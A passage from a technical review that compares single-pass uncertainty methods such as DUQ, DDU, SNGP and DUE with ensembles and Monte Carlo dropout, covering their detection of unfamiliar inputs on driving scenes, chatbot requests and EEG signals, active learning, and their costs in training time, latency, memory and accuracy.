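| DDU | 0.731 | 0.467 | −0.038 |
| MIR | 0.729 | 0.744 | 0.619 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.846 | 0.843 | 0.730 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.835 | 0.863 | 0.812 |

According to the paper, SNGP consistently outperforms softmax entropy, but on CARLA-C it was very slightly worse on both measures. Even the ensemble beat softmax entropy on only one of them. The more elaborate methods therefore had almost no advantage under changing light and weather, although they did have one under artificial corruption.

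DDU was worse than chance on CARLA-C, so its density did not reliably show which pixels the network had labelled correctly. The networks segmented the scenes about equally well, which suggests that the problem is the uncertainty score. Postels and colleagues advise against relying purely on distance or density in feature space when the score must reflect the chance of error.

### Does a stronger constraint help?

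If preserving distances improves uncertainty estimates, a stronger constraint should improve them further, at least until it hurts accuracy. Postels and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits with constraints of different strengths, then rotated the test digits from 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 20. The rank correlation between constraint strength and rAULC was −0.83 for DUQ, −0.43 for DDU, 0.61 for SNGP and 0.96 for MIR, whose constraint is not on distances.

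They conclude that the strength of a distance constraint is not strongly related to the quality of the uncertainty estimates, and report the same for OOD detection. They suggest this is because Euclidean distance between images has little meaning. DUQ is an exception, with a strong correlation in the wrong direction.

However, this experiment is weak evidence about the image networks used elsewhere in the literature. The feature extractor was a plain multilayer perceptron with three hidden layers of 100 units, apparently without residual connections. In such a network, spectral normalization sets no lower bound on the distances between features, so a stricter limit can encourage collapse. The signs for SNGP and DDU are also uncertain, because a smaller limit means a stronger constraint and it is unclear from the table which way the scale runs. Rotation is also an awkward test, since a 6 turned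 upside down looks like a 9.

### Requests to a chatbot

CLINC, the set of chatbot requests from the SNGP ablation, has 150 training sentences for each of 150 services, plus 1,500 out-of-scope requests. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the in-scope requests only and averaged the results of ten runs. SNGP's AUROC for detecting out-of-scope requests was 0.969, compared with 0.897 for plain BERT, 0.922 with normalization alone and 0.941 with the Gaussian process alone. SNGP's AUPR was 0.880, also higher than the ten-network ensemble's 0.862.

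The only dense layer in BERT that received spectral normalization was the pooler, which prepares the vector of a special classification token for the output layer. The trial is therefore good evidence for SNGP as a complete method, but it doesn't test a network that is constrained to preserve distances throughout.

The calibration errors were 0.014 for SNGP, 0.013 for the ensemble and 0.024 for plain BERT. They are hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues computed them on valid and out-of-scope requests together, and an out-of-scope request has no correct label among the 150 services.

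An AUROC of 0.969 can still mean many false alarms. Suppose the scores of valid and out-of-scope requests follow bell curves of equal width, and the chatbot uses a threshold that rejects 5% of valid requests. It would catch about 84% of out-of-scope requests with SNGP and 56% with plain BERT. If 100 of 10,000 requests are out of scope, SNGP would reject 84 of them along with 495 valid ones, so only about one rejection in seven would be correct. The benchmark doesn't measure how often real users make out-of-scope requests, or what they do after a wrong rejection.

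### Brain signals

Single-pass methods did much worse on brain signals. A brain–computer interface can let a person control a device by imagining movements, which the system identifies from electrical signals on the scalp (EEG). It has to assign every signal to a movement it knows, even when the user is doing something else. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a classifier could recognise such signals as unfamiliar.

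They used recordings from three public datasets with 9, 12 and 62 people. Each dataset has four classes, such as left hand, right hand, feet and rest. In the 12-person dataset, people actually performed the movements instead of imagining them. For each person, Mulder and colleagues trained a convolutional network on three classes and tested whether it was more uncertain about the fourth, then repeated this with each class left out in turn. The table gives the median AUROC:

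| Method | 9 people | 12 people | 62 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.547 | 0.545 | 0.665 |
| DUQ | 0.509 | 0.499 | 0.472 |
| DDU | 0.519 | 0.504 | 0.489 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.538 | 0.499 | 0.632 |
| Deep ensemble (5 networks) | 0.542 | 0.580 | 0.686 |
| Monte Carlo dropout (50 passes) | 0.597 | 0.737 | 0.679 |

DUQ and DDU were close to chance on all three datasets. Across the datasets, both were significantly worse than every other method, including plain softmax, and Monte Carlo dropout was significantly better than all others. Results also varied widely around the medians. In the 12-person dataset, the middle half of DDU's AUROCs spanned 0.39, so DDU worked for some combinations of person and class and gave reversed rankings for others.

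Mulder and colleagues attribute the general difficulty to noise. EEG signals are ambiguous even when the movement is familiar, so uncertainty can be higher on familiar signals than on unfamiliar ones. DDU's separation of density from ambiguity did not help, although it should be an advantage here. For most methods, detection was better where the classifier was more accurate. In the 62-person dataset, the rank correlation between detection and accuracy was 0.83 for Monte Carlo dropout and −0.05 for DDU.

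Unfamiliar signals may be weaker than familiar ones, which could explain DDU's failure. If a class has 100 independent features, a familiar signal has a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 100 from the class mean. A signal that deviates from the mean half as much in every feature has a squared distance of 25, so DDU gives it a much higher density. Mulder and colleagues found that familiar signals often produced stronger activations than unfamiliar ones. The Gaussians may also have been poorly estimated, since the two smaller datasets left only about 90 to 108 training examples per class.

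The study gives good reason for caution about using these scores on noisy data, but it is a weak test of distance preservation. Mulder and colleagues applied spectral normalization only to the penultimate layer. They also trained DUQ as a separate output layer on a frozen feature extractor, so its gradient penalty could not change the features. In the 12-person dataset, this output layer also classified familiar movements much worse than the softmax did (AUROC 0.816 against 0.958). Because the data were recordings, the study could not test how users react when a device rejects an input and does not move.

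### Choosing which examples to label

Active learning uses the uncertainty score to choose which examples to label next. Researchers simulate it by hiding labels they already have and revealing them only for the examples the program selects.

Mukhoti and colleagues also compared DDU with an ensemble of three networks on handwritten digits. To reach 90% accuracy on ordinary digits, the ensemble needed 155 labels when it selected by mutual information and 185 when it selected by predictive entropy, while DDU needed 160. In the pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every ordinary one, DDU and the ensemble using mutual information both did well, but the ensemble using predictive entropy did worse because it kept selecting ambiguous digits. On CIFAR-10, they started with 1,000 labels and added 500 at a time up to 20,000. DDU clearly outperformed softmax entropy there and did about as well as the ensemble.

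Hofman and colleagues also tested random choice and a version of each network that chooses examples by some other score, both of which these comparisons leave out. On CIFAR-10, they trained ResNet-18 classifiers, starting with 1,000 labels and adding more in nine rounds, and averaged accuracy over the process. Ensembles did best, and DUQ came close with a single network. DUQ had been worse than an ordinary network at OOD detection in the same benchmark, so success at one task doesn't guarantee success at the other.

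Much of the ensembles' advantage came from being better classifiers rather than from choosing better examples. Even with randomly chosen examples, the ensembles matched an ordinary network that used margin sampling, which picks inputs whose two most likely classes have nearly equal probabilities. Margin sampling was still the best way to choose examples overall. Crediting DUQ's good result to its distance score would therefore require separating how well it chose examples from how well it classified them.

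Uncertainty methods did worse on two tabular datasets. Hofman and colleagues trained small networks on 1,000 labelled rows and added 1,000 more in each of ten rounds. No method beat an ordinary network when the added rows were chosen by margin sampling, and most did not beat one when the rows were chosen at random. Total uncertainty, which includes ambiguity, consistently worked better than epistemic uncertainty alone.

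This seems to contradict the Dirty-MNIST result, where choosing ambiguous examples wasted labels. The kind of ambiguity may explain the difference. The ambiguous digits were designed to have several plausible labels, while uncertain predictions in ordinary data are often near a decision boundary that the network has not yet located precisely, and labels there help to locate it. A score that ignores ambiguity is therefore most useful when the pool contains many examples that even a person could not label reliably.

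## What the constraint costs in training, inference and accuracy

All single-pass methods predict faster than an ensemble, but some don't train faster. DUQ's gradient penalty makes it take about as long to train as five ordinary networks, while spectral normalization adds only a few percent to training time.

### Training with a gradient penalty

Van Amersfoort and colleagues timed DUQ with a ResNet-18 and DUE with a Wide ResNet, both on CIFAR-10. They ran both tests on a GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card.

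| Method | Network | Seconds per epoch | Relative to softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | ResNet-18 | 21 | 1 |
| DUQ without the penalty | ResNet-18 | 27 | 1.3 |
| DUQ with the penalty | ResNet-18 | 103 | 4.9 |
| Ensemble of five | ResNet-18 | 105 | 5 |
| Softmax | Wide ResNet | 103 | 1 |
| DUE, ten inducing points | Wide ResNet | 107 | 1.04 |

The ensemble's 105 seconds per epoch is five times the softmax network's 21. Over the 75 epochs of training, a softmax network takes 26 minutes, and DUQ and the ensemble both take a little over two hours. DUQ is faster than the ensemble only at test time, when it no longer computes the penalty. It is then about four times faster than the ensemble and 25% slower than a softmax network.

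The penalty is slow because it requires a second differentiation. Ordinary training runs the network forwards and then backwards to get the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. But DUQ's loss includes the gradient of the kernel values with respect to the input. The program needs one backward pass to compute that gradient, then must differentiate the whole calculation, including that pass, with respect to the weights.

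Suppose a network has one weight and computes $f(x) = wx^2$. Its gradient with respect to the input is $2wx$, so the penalty is $[(2wx)^2 - 1]^2$. At $w = 1$ and $x = 1$, the gradient is 2 and the penalty is 9. Reducing the penalty in training requires computing how the input gradient changes with $w$, which is the mixed second derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial w\,\partial x = 2x$. Drucker and LeCun used this technique in 1992 to improve generalization and called it double backpropagation.

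The penalty should double the training time, according to a rough count of matrix multiplications. Training actually took 3.8 times as long (103 seconds against 27), and much of the extra time probably comes from how the software handles second derivatives. The program also has to keep the intermediate results of the first backward pass in memory until it finishes the second.

### Training with spectral normalization

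One round of power iteration and the norm estimate multiply a layer's weight matrix by a vector three times. Training on one example also takes about three such multiplications per layer: one forwards and two backwards. Spectral normalization therefore costs about as much as adding one example to each batch. That is 0.8% for DUE's batches of 128 and 3% for the batches of 32 per processor core in the SNGP experiments. (Liu and colleagues give the cost as proportional to the sum of the layer widths, but for a dense layer it is proportional to the number of weights.)

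These estimates agree with DUE's timings, in which spectral normalization and the Gaussian process together added 4 seconds to a 103-second epoch. Van Amersfoort and colleagues report this as a 3% increase, although their figures give 3.9%. The same paper lists SNGP as taking the same time as a softmax network and DUQ as taking 3.5 times as long. SV-DKL, the deep kernel method that places its inducing points on a grid, took twice as long because it inverts a larger matrix.

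Total training time also depends on the number of epochs. Liu and colleagues trained SNGP for 250 epochs on the CIFAR datasets, 25% more than the 200 in the original Wide ResNet recipe. On the chatbot requests, they trained it for 40 epochs, compared with 150 in BERT's usual recipe.

DDU needs one more pass through the training data to fit its Gaussians. This pass only runs forwards, so it takes roughly a third as much computation as a training epoch. Updating a covariance matrix with 640 features takes about 410,000 multiplications per image, compared with 5.2 billion for the Wide ResNet itself.

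### Time per prediction

Liu and colleagues measured the time per prediction for SNGP and its rivals. They trained the networks on Google's TPU v2 chips, but don't separately state the hardware for these timings. The ensemble has ten networks and Monte Carlo dropout uses ten passes. The table gives milliseconds per example:

| Method | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | BERT, chatbot requests |
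|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 3.91 | 5.20 | 10.42 |
| Spectral normalization only | 5.20 | 6.20 | 17.36 |
| Gaussian process only | 5.58 | 6.82 | 18.93 |
| SNGP | 6.25 | 6.94 | 17.36 |
| DUQ | 8.68 | 6.51 | 15.60 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 27.10 | 46.79 | 85.62 |
| Deep ensemble | 38.10 | 42.06 | 84.46 |

SNGP was five to six times faster than the ensemble, but 33% to 67% slower than a plain network. Liu and colleagues understate this slowdown, which was 60% on CIFAR-10, when they describe SNGP as maintaining the latency of a single network.

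The small differences in this table are unreliable. The plain network took 33% longer on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, although the two networks differ only by 90 extra outputs, which add about 58,000 multiplications to 5.2 billion. Spectral normalization seems to have added a third to the test time on CIFAR-10 and two-thirds on BERT, where it applies to a single layer. It should add no time, because the weights are fixed after training and the program can store them already rescaled.

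SNGP's calculations don't account for its overhead either. With ten classes and 1,024 random features, computing the variances takes about 10 million multiplications, or 0.2% of the network's total. The rest of the overhead probably comes from the software, and a better implementation could reduce it.

The ensemble's time is close to ten times that of a plain network, so its members evidently ran one after another. On ten processors they could run at the same time and finish about as quickly as one network, but the total computation would still be about ten times as large.

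### Memory with many classes

All these timings come from tasks with at most 150 classes. The output layers need much more computation with more classes, because several of the methods keep a separate matrix for each class.

SNGP's covariance matrix for one class has 1,024 × 1,024 entries. At four bytes per entry, each class needs 4.2 megabytes, which adds up to 42 megabytes for the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 and 4.2 gigabytes for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Liu and colleagues used 2,048 features for BERT, so separate matrices for the 150 services would take 2.5 gigabytes, almost six times as much memory as BERT's weights.

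An implementation can save memory by sharing one matrix among all classes. The matrices differ only in the factor $p_{ik}(1-p_{ik})$, where $p_{ik}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ for training example $i$. Replacing this factor with a constant makes all the matrices the same and reduces the total for ImageNet to 4.2 megabytes. The variance then no longer depends on the class or on the classifier's confidence on its training data, but it still depends on how close the new input is to the training data, which is what matters for detection. Using fewer random features also saves memory but makes the kernel approximation less accurate. With 256 features instead of 1,024, the separate matrices would take 0.26 gigabytes, and the typical error in the kernel would double to about 0.06.

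DDU and DUQ can both need a lot of memory on ImageNet. With the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, DDU's covariance matrices take 16.8 gigabytes. Computing the density for one image takes about 4 billion multiplications, roughly as many as running the ResNet-50, although using the symmetry of the matrices halves this. DUQ's class matrices would also take 16.8 gigabytes if its centroids were as long as the feature vector, and training would take several times more because of the gradients. This may be why Mucsányi and colleagues ran into memory problems with DUQ and left it out of their ImageNet benchmark.

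DUE learns a covariance matrix over its inducing points for each class. With ten classes and ten points, these matrices have 1,000 entries in total, but with 1,000 classes and 1,000 points they would have a billion and take up 4 gigabytes. The 4% overhead measured on CIFAR-10 may therefore not hold for ImageNet.

### Accuracy

A gradient penalty with a weight of 0.5 reduced DUQ's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.2% to 93.2%, which means about a sixth more mistakes. On pictures of clothing, the same weight reduced accuracy from 92.4% to 92.0%.

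Spectral normalization has hardly any effect on accuracy in the published tables. The first two columns below come from Liu and colleagues, with ten networks in the ensemble, and the third comes from the DUE paper, with five:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, DUE paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Wide ResNet | 96.0% | 79.8% | 96.2% |
| Spectral normalization only | 96.0% | 79.9% | |
| SNGP | 95.9% | 79.9% | 96.0% |
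| DUQ | 94.7% | 78.5% | 94.9% |
| DUE | | | 95.6% |
| Deep ensemble | 96.6% | 80.2% | 96.6% |

Jimenez and Katzfuss likewise got 96.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 both with and without spectral normalization. But SNGP's limit of 6 is too loose to guarantee that the network preserves distances, so this result doesn't show that a network can preserve them without losing accuracy.

DUE lost 0.6 percentage points of accuracy, which again means about a sixth more mistakes. The drop could come from its Gaussian process, its tighter limit of 3, or its normalization of the batch normalization layers.

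Ensembles are more accurate than a single network, so comparing a single-pass method only with a plain network understates the accuracy it gives up. In the DUE paper, the ensemble had an error rate of 3.4%, compared with 4.0% for SNGP and 4.4% for DUE.

### Training failures

DUQ is the hardest of these methods to train. Neither Mukhoti and colleagues nor Postels and colleagues could get it to converge on CIFAR-100. Kotelevskii and colleagues got results on that dataset, but DUQ's AUROCs varied between training runs with standard deviations of 0.063 to 0.084, compared with 0.006 to 0.031 for DDU. Liu and colleagues report 78.5% accuracy for DUQ on CIFAR-100, only 1.3 points below their plain network. DUQ can therefore be trained with many classes, but success seems to depend on details that differed between the groups.

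Postels and colleagues blame noisy class centroids, and the number of images per class supports this explanation. A batch of 128 images contains about 13 images per class on CIFAR-10 but only 1.3 on CIFAR-100, so each centroid update there relies on one or two images. A slower moving average would reduce the noise, but the centroids would lag further behind the changing features.

Methods with spectral normalization are more stable to train. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained DUE from scratch with the Wide ResNet's usual learning rate, dropout rate and optimizer. Earlier deep kernel methods required pretraining the network with an ordinary output layer, and SV-DKL also used batches of 5,000. However, DUE's limit on batch normalization depends on a running estimate of each channel's variance. Fluctuations in this estimate can make training unstable, so van Amersfoort and colleagues averaged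 it over more batches.

### Setting the strength without unfamiliar examples

The strength of the constraint is hard to choose because the developer doesn't know which unfamiliar inputs the system will receive, and accuracy on familiar data is generally highest when the constraint is weakest.

DUQ has two settings to choose, the length scale $\sigma$ and the penalty weight $\lambda$. Van Amersfoort and colleagues first set $\lambda$ to zero and picked the length scale, 0.1, that gave the best validation accuracy. They acknowledge that this value may not be the best for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Both of their procedures for choosing $\lambda$ have weaknesses.

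For the clothing network, the paper used notMNIST as a stand-in for unknown inputs. This works only if the stand-in resembles what the system will later meet, which the paper warns can't be relied on in general. The measurement was also too noisy to identify the best weight for the constraint. Across seven weights, the AUROC on notMNIST ranged only from 0.933 to 0.946, while its standard deviation between runs was as high as 0.019.

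Checking how well the score separates wrong predictions from right ones, as they did for CIFAR-10, needs no unfamiliar data, but it doesn't measure how well the score detects unfamiliar inputs. Many mistakes on familiar images come from ambiguity, and a score can be good at finding those mistakes and bad at finding unfamiliar inputs, or the reverse. DDU's density detects house numbers well but was worse than softmax entropy at finding mistakes in the tests by Postels and colleagues. The check is also imprecise because mistakes are rare. A network with 94% accuracy makes about 600 mistakes on 10,000 validation images, so an AUROC near 0.9 would have a standard error of about 0.008.

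Choosing the smallest spectral normalization limit that doesn't noticeably reduce accuracy also requires only familiar data, but this rule is imprecise. It gave a limit of 6 for SNGP and 3 for DUE on the same architecture and dataset. Because the rule doesn't involve testing whether the limit improves detection, it can also give a limit that is too loose to have any effect.

Tuning the constraint's strength also takes time. Trying $c$ = 0.9, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 requires seven training runs, while a five-network ensemble needs five and has no constraint to tune. Trying seven penalty weights for DUQ on CIFAR-10, including zero, would take about 31 times as long as training one softmax network. Shorter trial runs would reduce the time, and a developer can reuse the result for similar tasks.

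### Retraining and restrictions on the network

Spectral normalization and gradient penalties act during training, so a team with a finished classifier has to retrain or at least fine-tune it, because rescaling its weights afterwards would change its predictions. Repeating the original training of a large pretrained model is usually impractical, so the constraint can be applied only during fine-tuning or to a few added layers. Post-hoc detectors require no further training of the network. NUQ, for example, works on the features of an existing network, and Kotelevskii and colleagues computed its scores for all their ImageNet test sets in about five minutes on an ordinary processor.

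The constraint also limits the choice of architecture. Spectral normalization gives a lower bound on distances only with residual connections, which excludes networks such as VGG-16. Reversible networks have a stronger guarantee, but they can't reduce the number of dimensions. A 224 × 224 colour photograph contains 150,528 numbers, and a reversible network has to keep that many up to its last layer. One covariance matrix for features of that size would take 91 gigabytes, so computing DDU's density would be impractical even if the network fitted in memory.

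DUQ is also limited to classification, because its loss requires classes. DUE can predict numerical quantities as well.

### What else the same budget could buy

Training five softmax networks takes about as long as training DUQ, and three together detect house numbers about as well as DUQ does. The AUROC was 0.927 for DUQ, 0.926 for three networks, 0.933 for five, 0.941 for ten and 0.942 for fifteen. Three networks take 63 seconds per epoch to train, compared with 103 for DUQ, but they take 2.4 times as long as DUQ to make a prediction.

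Which method takes less computing time overall depends on the number of predictions. Over 75 epochs, the three networks take 3,000 seconds less to train than DUQ. If a forward pass takes a third as long as a training step, they take 0.25 milliseconds longer per prediction. DUQ then takes less time overall after about 12 million predictions. A popular online service might make that many in a day, but a hospital laboratory might never need to.

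SNGP and DUE leave much less room for this trade. Training either one takes little more compute than training a single plain network, and SNGP takes 1.6 times as long as a plain network to make a CIFAR-10 prediction. An ordinary ensemble would exceed that budget because it has to train and run at least two networks.

Some ensembles save memory by sharing one set of weights among all members. Each member adjusts the shared weight matrix by multiplying it, entry by entry, by a matrix built from two vectors. For a layer with 640 inputs and 640 outputs, the shared matrix has 409,600 weights and each member adds only 1,280, so ten members need about 3% more memory than one network. But as Liu and colleagues point out, these ensembles still need several forward passes, so they don't save prediction time.

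A developer can also train one network to imitate the spread of an ensemble's predictions. That network needs only one pass per prediction, but the developer must train the ensemble first. An ensemble whose members share a feature extractor and differ only in their output layers also needs just one pass, though in the *probly* benchmark the disagreement between those layers did not detect unfamiliar inputs.

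A single-pass method can also beat an ensemble. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested DUE on a medical benchmark of about 750 cases, based on an infant health and development programme. The task was to predict how much each infant would benefit from treatment and to refer the 10% most uncertain cases to an expert. The error on the remaining cases was 0.48 for DUE and 0.76 for an ensemble of five networks. With random referrals, the error was 0.91 for DUE and 1.14 for the ensemble, so DUE made better predictions and chose better cases to refer.

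DUE's network for this task was small, had a limit of 0.95, and came much closer to meeting the theorem's conditions than the image networks do. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the constraint from that of the Gaussian process. DUE was also five times faster than the ensemble, although an ensemble takes little compute to train and run with only 750 cases and a three-layer network.
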